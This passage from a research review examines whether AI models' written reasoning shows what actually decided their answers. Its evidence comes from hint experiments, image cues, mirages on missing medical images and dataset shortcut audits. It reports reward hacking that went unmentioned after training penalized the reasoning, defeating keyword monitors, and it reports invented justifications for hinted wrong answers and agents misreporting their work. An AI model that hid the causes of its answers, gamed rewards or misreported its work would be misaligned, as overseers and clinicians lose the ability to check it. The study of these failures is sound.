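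One possible reason for the difference is that a wrong hint conflicts with the evidence in the question. Reasoning that ends at the hinted answer has to deal with that conflict, and mentioning the hint is one way to do so. A correct hint creates no conflict, because a good argument from legitimate features leads to the same answer.

### Judges and summaries

In the replication, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it mentioned the hints in its reasoning far more often. The differences remained when some of the questions were run through a second hosting company.

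The choice of judge explains part of the difference in mention rates. The replication mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 as its judge. When Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, judged the same transcripts, it found far fewer mentions, at a rate close to the published one. Nobody had labelled the transcripts by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was right. The choice of judge can't explain why R1 followed fewer wrong hints, because that count depends only on R1's answers.

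Two judges disagreed about R1's transcript for a contract law question, where the hint was metadata giving B as the answer. R1 worked through the legal rule, chose B and added that the metadata confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument seemed enough to reach B without it. But the question was in the sample only because R1 had given a different answer without the hint.

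Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on how a developer had trained the model than on its size. The rate also varies with the method of counting. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 points. The 25% and 39% from 2025 are therefore best read as results for two models, one set of hints and one judge.

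Developers of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so if a hint isn't mentioned, either the model or the summarizer may have left it out. In the replication, the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but their rates can't be compared directly with those of models whose full reasoning is available. Comparing how often a single model mentions correct and wrong hints is safer, as long as the summarizer treats both alike.

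### Cues in images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the experiment to vision-language models. They took 100 questions asking which of two objects, marked by coloured boxes in a photograph, is closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, identical except that a cue favoured the correct answer in one and the wrong answer in the other.

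Three of the cues were in the text: a hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The other three were in the image: a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right position of the objects.

The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy when the cue favours the correct answer minus its accuracy when the cue favours the wrong one. Suppose a model gets only the helpful version right in 20 of the 100 pairs and only the misleading version right in 5. The accuracy gap is then 15 percentage points. To check whether chance could produce it, Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the two results differ:

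χ² = (20 − 5)² ÷ (20 + 5) = 9.

A value this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. They examined the reasoning only for cues with a statistically significant gap. In this example, the mention rate would be calculated from the 20 pairs where the model failed only on the misleading version. The 5 pairs where it failed only on the other version suggest that some of the 20 are also noise, and an honest account of the reasoning in those pairs would not mention the cue.

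Another language model, GPT-4.1, sorted the reasoning by whether it gave the cue as a reason, mentioned the cue but dismissed it, or left it out. Only reasoning that gave the cue as a reason counted as faithful.

Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned cues much more often than the others. Ordinary models and models trained to imitate examples of written reasoning almost never mentioned them, even when the accuracy gap was large.

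The models trained by reinforcement learning still mentioned image cues less often than text cues. They mentioned a hint in the question more often than a hint written on the picture, and they hardly ever mentioned the box's thickness or the objects' positions. They also cited a cue as a reason more often when it pointed to the wrong answer, which agrees with the later replication on text. Adding worked examples in which the cue always marked the right answer did not make the models mention it more.

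Sometimes the reasoning supported one answer, but the model gave the other. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, and concluded from this that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning and suggest using it as a warning sign, because a reader can notice the contradiction without knowing which cue caused it.

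Contradictions in a model's reasoning are the weakest sign of a shortcut in the cases where a hospital would most need one. They were less common with image cues than with text cues, and less common when the cue favoured the correct answer. If a marker and a real opacity both point to pneumonia, the model can describe the opacity and conclude "pneumonia" without contradicting itself.

The researchers also tested cues that models had picked up from their ordinary training, including the background in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and gender in photographs of celebrities' faces, where most people with blond hair are women. All the models gave the background as a reason for their bird identifications at significant rates. None gave gender as a reason for its answer about hair colour, although many mentioned gender in their reasoning. These photographs did not come in matched pairs,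 so the accuracy gap is measured between different pictures and can't show that the cue decided any particular answer.

### Cues that a model cannot report

The simplest explanation for an omission is that the model can't put the cue into words, even when the image encoder passes it on. Box thickness and position almost never appear in the stated reasoning, which fits this explanation. It would apply even better to image compression or a slight difference in contrast, which most people can't describe either.

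But models often leave out cues that they can describe. The models that judged hair colour wrote about gender but did not give it as a reason. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found something similar with hints in text. It compared a reasoning model's thinking with the answer it then wrote for the user. Across 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the hint appeared as follows.

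| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In most of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but left it out of the answer. A clinician who saw only the answers would find no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The study searched for keywords, so its figures include thinking that referred to the hint only to reject it. These are not strict mention rates, but they show that the models could put the hint into words.

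A model could also notice a hint without being able to tell that the hint affected its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this more directly. The experimenters reliably changed models' answers by inserting text into their reasoning, then asked the models about the change. The models rarely acknowledged the inserted text, even when it was obviously responsible.

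One of the models, Qwen3-235B, reported the influence of the inserted reasoning in about 71% of cases when that reasoning was plausible, but in only 17.9% when it was extreme. The content of the inserted reasoning therefore also seems to affect whether the model reports its influence. A lack of access to what influenced the answer would not easily explain why the model reported the more obvious influence less often.

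### Respectable reasons

Language models learn to explain their answers largely from explanations written by people, who give respectable reasons. A radiology report might cite an opacity or fluid around the lung, but is unlikely to cite the hospital's corner marker. A model that has learned from such reports may cite the same kinds of findings regardless of what determined its diagnosis, like the imitating component that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

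A related hypothesis from Balasubramanian and colleagues is that a model mentions a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. People identify birds partly by where they see them, but inferring hair colour from gender is hard to defend. The very low mention rates of models trained to imitate written reasoning also fit this hypothesis. However, those models differed from the others in more than training, and the researchers acknowledge having no theory of why models mention some cues more than others.

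The hints about unauthorized access fit this explanation less well. If models left out disreputable reasons, they should mention these hints less often than most. R1 did mention the group of hints that included this one less often, at 19% compared with 39% over all hints. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the group more often, at 41% compared with 25%. R1 readily acknowledged harmful hints in the logic puzzles, which is also evidence against the explanation. Perhaps a message about unauthorized access is striking enough that a careful model comments on it, unlike a black square. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by changing the text that a model learned from.

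### Reasons that follow the answer

A cue can also affect the reasoning without appearing as a step in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in a small reasoning model, using 40 questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer noticeably more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

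They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model only the first sentence of that chain of thought, and had it continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. If the hint had worked by causing one bad step, the share should have jumped when they added that step.

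Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At many points a model has some freedom in which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. The hint slightly biases each choice, and the biases add up. These models often write "Wait" when they start to reconsider, and the word appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The individual sentences were plausible enough that the model did not immediately reject them when it continued without the hint.

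A marker on an X-ray might work in the same way. If it made the model lean slightly toward pneumonia from the start, the model could describe an ambiguous shadow as an opacity and never consider a harmless explanation. Each sentence of its reasoning would be defensible, even though the marker had affected all of them. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected questions and chains of thought in which an unmentioned hint had a clear effect.

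A similar pattern appeared when a model decided whether to interview a job applicant. The résumé stayed the same, but the name was changed to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Such biases are almost never mentioned in a model's reasoning. The reasoning instead contained ordinary-sounding judgments, such as that the applicant was overqualified, and some of these strongly affected the decision. The name changed how likely the model was to make particular judgments, which helps explain the bias in its decisions.

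In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each answer option was after each reasoning step in 18 vision-language models. The option a model finally chose was often the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Later steps mostly made that option more probable, whether or not it was correct.

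Stated reasoning does sometimes contribute to the answer. On mathematics problems with diagrams, the models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they completed more of their steps, while the other models' accuracy changed little. Reasoning steps may also add little to diagnosis from a single film, since much of the difficulty is in seeing the abnormality, but these experiments used school subjects and physics problems rather than medical images.

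Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also added misleading text hints to problems that the models could solve from the picture alone. The models trained to reason were more likely than the others to mention the hint, but their long, fluent reasoning could still seem to be based on the picture when the answer followed the hint. The other models referred to hints less openly, but their shorter reasoning contradicted the picture more often, which a reader could notice.

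### Training that penalizes the mention

Developers can also accidentally teach a model to leave out a cue. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such accident at Google involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during training by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. Like a shortcut in an X-ray dataset, a reward hack lets a model succeed for the wrong reason, though it exploits the grader rather than a correlation in the images.

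In one training run, Google penalized reward hacking and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore reduce the penalty either by hacking less or by writing about it less. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

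Over the same period, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

In a comparable run where the reasoning could not affect the grade, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

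Models can leave out the deciding cue even without a penalty on their reasoning. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on questions with wrong hints and rewarded them for choosing the hinted answer. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented arguments for why the wrong answer was right. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the training did not favour an honest account over an invented one.

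Rewarding final answers does not always lower the mention rate, though. When Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, where reasoning helps find the solution, its mention rate rose at first. It then levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on the other, despite much more training.

A medical developer could create pressure like that in the Google run by training a model on doctors' ratings of its explanations. A doctor would reasonably give a low rating to "pneumonia, because of the corner marker". The model could improve its rating by no longer relying on the marker, or by still relying on it but citing the opacity instead. If the doctors rate only the text, both changes get the same reward.

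### Why omission does not establish deception

Researchers sometimes describe omissions as concealment. Anthropic, summarizing the 2025 experiments, wrote that reasoning models very often hide their true thought processes, and Young writes of models that suppress an acknowledgment. But deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, and an omission can mislead a reader just as badly without that aim. All of the mechanisms above can produce such an omission. A model that can't describe a scanner's contrast leaves it out, and so does one that has learned to write in the style of a radiology report.

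Showing that a model intended to deceive would require other evidence, such as reasoning in which it plans to keep the reader from finding out. *why do models task game* looked for such plans in cases where AI agents had misreported their own work, and often found none. Typically the agent wrote only that it would now summarize what it had done, and then produced a misleading summary. The study leaves open whether the agents intended to deceive or had a habit that happens to result in deception. It also found that models which cheated more on such tasks tended to make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often, though the two habits could have a common cause in how developers trained the models.

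A model looks most like it is concealing a hint when the hint appears in its thinking but not in its answer. Even then, it may just be following the way people write answers. They usually give the grounds for a conclusion and leave out how they came to think of it. A model that has learned this convention would drop the hint from its answer regardless of who was going to read it. Experimenters could test this by varying what they tell the model about its readers. If the model left out the hint mainly when the reader would object to it, this explanation would be much harder to defend.

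## Clinically plausible reasons for answers reached another way

Radiologists describe most chest X-rays with a few standard phrases, such as "the heart is a normal size" and "the lungs are clear." A language model trained on thousands of these reports can write another one without an X-ray. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray but attached no image. GPT-5 returned a report with the usual headings, described a normal-sized heart and clear lungs, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

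A mirage is a model's description of an image it was never given. Mirages are useful for studying stated reasoning because researchers already know that the model didn't see the findings it cites.

### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car license plates, and sent them to AI models without any images. They tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All three companies have since released newer models. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models did neither in more than 60% of their responses. For most models, this rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

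The details in a mirage can be convincing. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and cited the filtering units that a pathologist would look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle and cited its branching fibers. Either explanation would be a good one if a slide had shown that tissue.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, each time falsely stating that an image was attached. In these medical mirages, the model named diseases far more often than it found nothing wrong, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with detailed reasons. The companies' chat apps noticed missing images more often than the versions developers use, but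 this advantage seemed to disappear when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

### Right answers without the image

A mirage can also lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues measured how often this happens with a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without the images and 65.5% with them, so its mirage score was 67%. Across four models and six benchmarks, each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were at the upper end.

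These scores overstate how much models can infer from the text, because they include lucky guesses. Random guessing among five options gets 20% right, and subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers the ratio from 67% to 52%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose 430 test questions all have yes-or-no answers. A model with 75% accuracy with the images would get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random without them.

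Asadi and colleagues also write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Some of their counts don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images, and adding the images raised its accuracy by 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest the images helped this model more than the averages imply.

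Newer models show the same pattern. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Thirteen open-weight model configurations averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% with the full question and about 61.6% without the image.

None of this shows that a model ignores an image when it has one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, found that written reasoning can even make the answer depend more on the image. They gradually blurred medical images and measured two models' accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy fell much faster as the blur increased, and it also fell more when the image was missing or completely black. Some of the loss in those last two cases could come from the models declining to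 answer because they had no usable image, but this is less likely to explain the drop on partly blurred images.

With clear images, all seven models that Wu and colleagues compared had lower average accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a model puts a subtle finding into words too early, it then builds on its own mistake.

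### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. They used the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On a private test set from the same collection, the trained model beat every commercial vision-language model in the comparison and outscored the average radiologist by more than 10%.

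Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably hadn't seen the questions before this training. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. Researchers had found the same weakness in language benchmarks years earlier by training models on only part of each question. The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence of who is better at reading X-rays, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions to learn which option is usually right. It also doesn't show that the commercial models relied on the same patterns.

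The small model wrote explanations too. Asadi and colleagues describe these as comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. They don't describe a blinded test of whether readers could tell the two apart, so the claim depends on their own comparison. Even a rough resemblance is informative, because this model could never have seen an opacity. An opacity it cites may still be on the X-ray, since the question's wording can hint at what the X-ray shows. A radiologist who checked the citation against the image would then find nothing wrong with it.

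### Answering and guessing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this can miss many such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks with the images removed. One version of the prompt did not mention that the image was missing, while the other said so and asked for a best guess with a reason.

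Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two. The researchers infer that the model works in two modes, and that when it behaves as if it had an image, it uses patterns that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. This is possible, but they tested only one model and did not examine its internals. The request to guess might simply have made it reason differently about the text. Either way, benchmark designers can't conclude from a low score on open guessing that the questions need their images.

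Some of the patterns may come from the benchmarks, which are public and can end up in training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for comparing models on the questions that need an image. They first give every model the whole benchmark without images. They then remove each question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the rest, this time with images. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

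| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

About three-quarters of each benchmark is removed, but not all of those questions were flawed. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would get a given question right with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so roughly half of a good benchmark would be removed by chance.

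Cleaning also biases the remaining questions against the models that took part. It keeps only the questions that a model answered wrongly from the text alone, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This can explain how GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The low score reflects both how well the model interprets images and how often the text still led it to a wrong answer.

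Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which models take part, and that a model left out of the cleaning can't be fairly compared with the others. They point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases the second- and third-ranked models swapped places and ended only about five and ten questions apart, so the swaps could be due to chance.

B-Clean removes questions that a model can answer from the text alone, but it does not remove shortcuts in the image. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray would fail without the image and succeed with it, as would a model that based its diagnosis on the lungs.

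### Three commercial models on exam questions

Written exam questions let an experimenter check individual reasons by deleting a single fact. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also have successors now. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

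They removed the evidence that a reasoning step cited, although they describe this as removing the step itself. The experiment therefore tests for citations that are true but have no effect on the answer. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

The other 90% of the citations may still have influenced the answers. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. If the silver hair is deleted, the other signs still point to the same disease, so the hair could have contributed to the diagnosis without being necessary for it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one item at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the cited evidence mattered.

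They put more weight on a second result. Deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, by 28 percentage points for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. But the models had initially answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT. Models also tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt without any deletion.

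In another experiment, the prompt contained three worked examples in which the correct option was always B. This had almost no effect on the models, which chose B only 1% to 2% of the time when it was wrong. None of the explanations mentioned the position, but this wasn't an omission, because the position hadn't influenced the answers.

When the researchers added an explicit hint that a particular wrong option was correct, the models switched to it on 72% to 82% of the questions. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A program counted these mentions by searching for certain phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. It isn't surprising that the models followed the hint, since it was close to an instruction, but it is more surprising that ChatGPT and Gemini then explained the wrong answer on medical grounds.

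Explanations can also leave out legitimate features. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each fact in 30 medical exam questions affected a model's answer with how much the explanation implied it did. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clinical test results tended to have a large effect, but the explanations only sometimes reflected this. A doctor would have accepted a test result as a reason, so a tendency to hide illegitimate cues can't explain these omissions.

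### Whether a reader can catch the problem

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople judge the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy, logic, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and the laypeople rated how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers were. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most measures. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had judged those answers more accurate and complete.

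The physicians were more discerning, but they could judge only the medical quality of the answers, not how the model reached them. Giving clinicians a model known to use a shortcut is a better test of whether explanations expose it.

Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray as explanations, according to the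 University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they did not come close to undoing the harm.

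These heatmaps made the evidence of a shortcut visible by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, such as the low bone density common in people over 80. Written reasons that cite an opacity would give a clinician even less to notice. But a sentence stating that the patient's age decided the answer would be much easier to understand than a bright patch over a bone. We can't tell from the study how clinicians would respond to either kind of written reason.

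There is less evidence on written reasons, partly because most studies of doctors working with language models measured diagnostic accuracy and neglected the explanations, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Showing the physicians the chain of thought did not restore it.

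Even a suggestion by itself can sway doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers. In all of these experiments the doctors had a wrong answer to catch, which they wouldn't have if a shortcut led to the right answer.

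A hospital might hope to use a second model as the checker. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to decide whether statements about cancer scans matched the scans. Some of the statements were false. In some conditions, the models also received a rationale written by a language model or a clinician. The table gives the share of false statements each model caught.

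| Checking model | No rationale | Model-written rationale | Clinician-written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Four of the five models missed clearly more errors when a clinician had written the rationale. Nguyen and colleagues think the professional style made the false statements more persuasive. Model-written rationales had inconsistent effects, with a large drop for Med-Flamingo and small gains for the two Gemini models.

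The first column overstates how well the checkers performed. In every condition, at least 47% of the statements they flagged as false were true. If half of all the statements were false, Gemini 2.5 Flash without a rationale would have flagged about 96% of the true ones too, so it was flagging nearly everything. The clinicians' rationales made the models more likely to accept statements, but most of these models could hardly distinguish true statements from false ones in the first place.

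### The gap between the two bodies of evidence

The best evidence that medical models learn shortcuts comes from classifiers that relied on hospitals or stamped symbols, and these output only scores. The best evidence that models leave out the deciding cue comes from experiments on models that write out their reasoning, but the experimenters usually added the cue at test time, and most of the questions weren't medical. We have to combine these findings to conclude that a medical model will leave a shortcut it learned in training out of its stated reasoning.

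A direct test would be to train a shortcut into a medical vision-language model and see whether it still gives clinically plausible reasons for its answers. A search found no such study. Recent work tends to look for shortcuts outside a model's written reasons. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), for example, considers a classifier whose training X-rays show a chest drain in every case of collapsed lung, and examines the model's internal features.

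The closest study found, *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), compared three versions of one vision-language model: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained the same way on medical questions with images. The study tested each version on 400 questions with the correct image, a plain gray image, or a different image from the same benchmark.

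| Version | Accuracy with the correct image | Answers that changed with a different image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% |

The version trained on images was the most accurate, but its answers depended least on which image it saw. Training that rewarded only correct answers may have taught it to rely more on the text. All the versions still wrote as if they were reading the image, describing something visible in 68% to 74% of responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, they did this but gave the same answer when the image was swapped.

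That last figure probably overstates the problem. If the question is whether the liver looks normal and both scans show a normal liver, a careful model should give the same answer twice. The study also differs from the missing experiment in that nobody planted a particular cue, so nobody could check whether the reasoning mentioned it.

Wang and colleagues edited arrows, boxes and similar marks out of 200 medical images and ran each model ten times on both versions. Another model judged whether the explanations for the original images used the mark. For the two configurations of Google's MedGemma, 41.4% of the explanations did, but a correct answer became wrong when the mark was gone in only 4.9% of those cases. For six configurations of Qwen3.5, the corresponding figures were 40.7% and 13.8%.

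A model can therefore mention a cue that made no difference to whether its answer was right, whereas the usual concern is that it relies on a cue without mentioning it. A hospital that counted such mentions would overestimate how much the model relied on the marks. These figures cover only explanations that mention a mark, so they can't show how often a mark changed the answer but went unmentioned. The marks were already in the images, often to point out the relevant finding, and the researchers had not trained the models to associate them with a diagnosis.

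Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would stamp symbols on training X-rays, as Palepu and Beam did, and train a vision-language model on those X-rays and their ordinary reports. They would then erase the symbols from test X-rays, keep the cases where the diagnosis changed, and count how often the model's original reasoning had cited the symbol.

The hint experiments suggest that the count would be low, since models mention image cues less than text cues and helpful cues less than misleading ones. But a cue learned from thousands of films might behave differently from a line added to a prompt. Repeating the experiment with a cue that has no obvious name, such as a slight change in image compression, could show whether the omissions depend on the model having words for the cue.

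## Data audits that find cues predicting the label

A data audit searches a dataset for anything that predicts the label, without querying the model under test. When experimenters add a cue themselves, such as a symbol stamped on an X-ray, they know what to test for, but in ordinary data someone has to find the cues first. Many of the methods come from language research. In 2018, two groups found that a simple classifier could answer most questions in a popular test correctly after reading only one of the two sentences in each.

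### Sentences written to order

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves it open. The Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

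Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied the habits of workers who wrote hypotheses about captions in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The workers often made the caption vaguer to write a true hypothesis, added a purpose to write a possible one, and added a negation to write a false one. For example, one caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks who was talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (true), that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family (possible), and that she was not taking money for them (false). Each habit left traces in the wording, which researchers call annotation artifacts.

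The word "sleeping" predicted contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. So did "cat", probably because many of the captions were about dogs. The instructions may also have influenced workers' word choices, since the sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and workers used similar wording for the same labels.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a text classifier on the hypotheses, without the premises, to measure how well the hypotheses predict the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table also includes MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from sources such as fiction and telephone speech.

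| Test set | Always guessing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them a model given only the hypotheses was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it reached 86.6% accuracy, while the best published result was 80.6%.

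Poliak and colleagues point out that some of this success might come from knowledge about the world rather than shortcuts. Someone who knows biology could guess that a science text supports "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" without reading the text. But such knowledge can't explain why the word "cat" would signal a contradiction.

These results show that the cues are available, but a model that reads both sentences may not rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into questions that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences had 93.4% accuracy on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests that the model relied on the cues, although questions without give-away words might also be harder for other reasons.

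### A cue that needs both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can't find a cue that depends on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied one such cue, word overlap, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training data where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and found that "entailment" was the right label for 2,158 and the wrong one for 261. Guessing "entailment" from word overlap would be wrong, for example, if the premise were "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis were "The doctor paid the actor".

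They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the rule gives the right answer for exactly half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always correct when the rule was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had been swapped.

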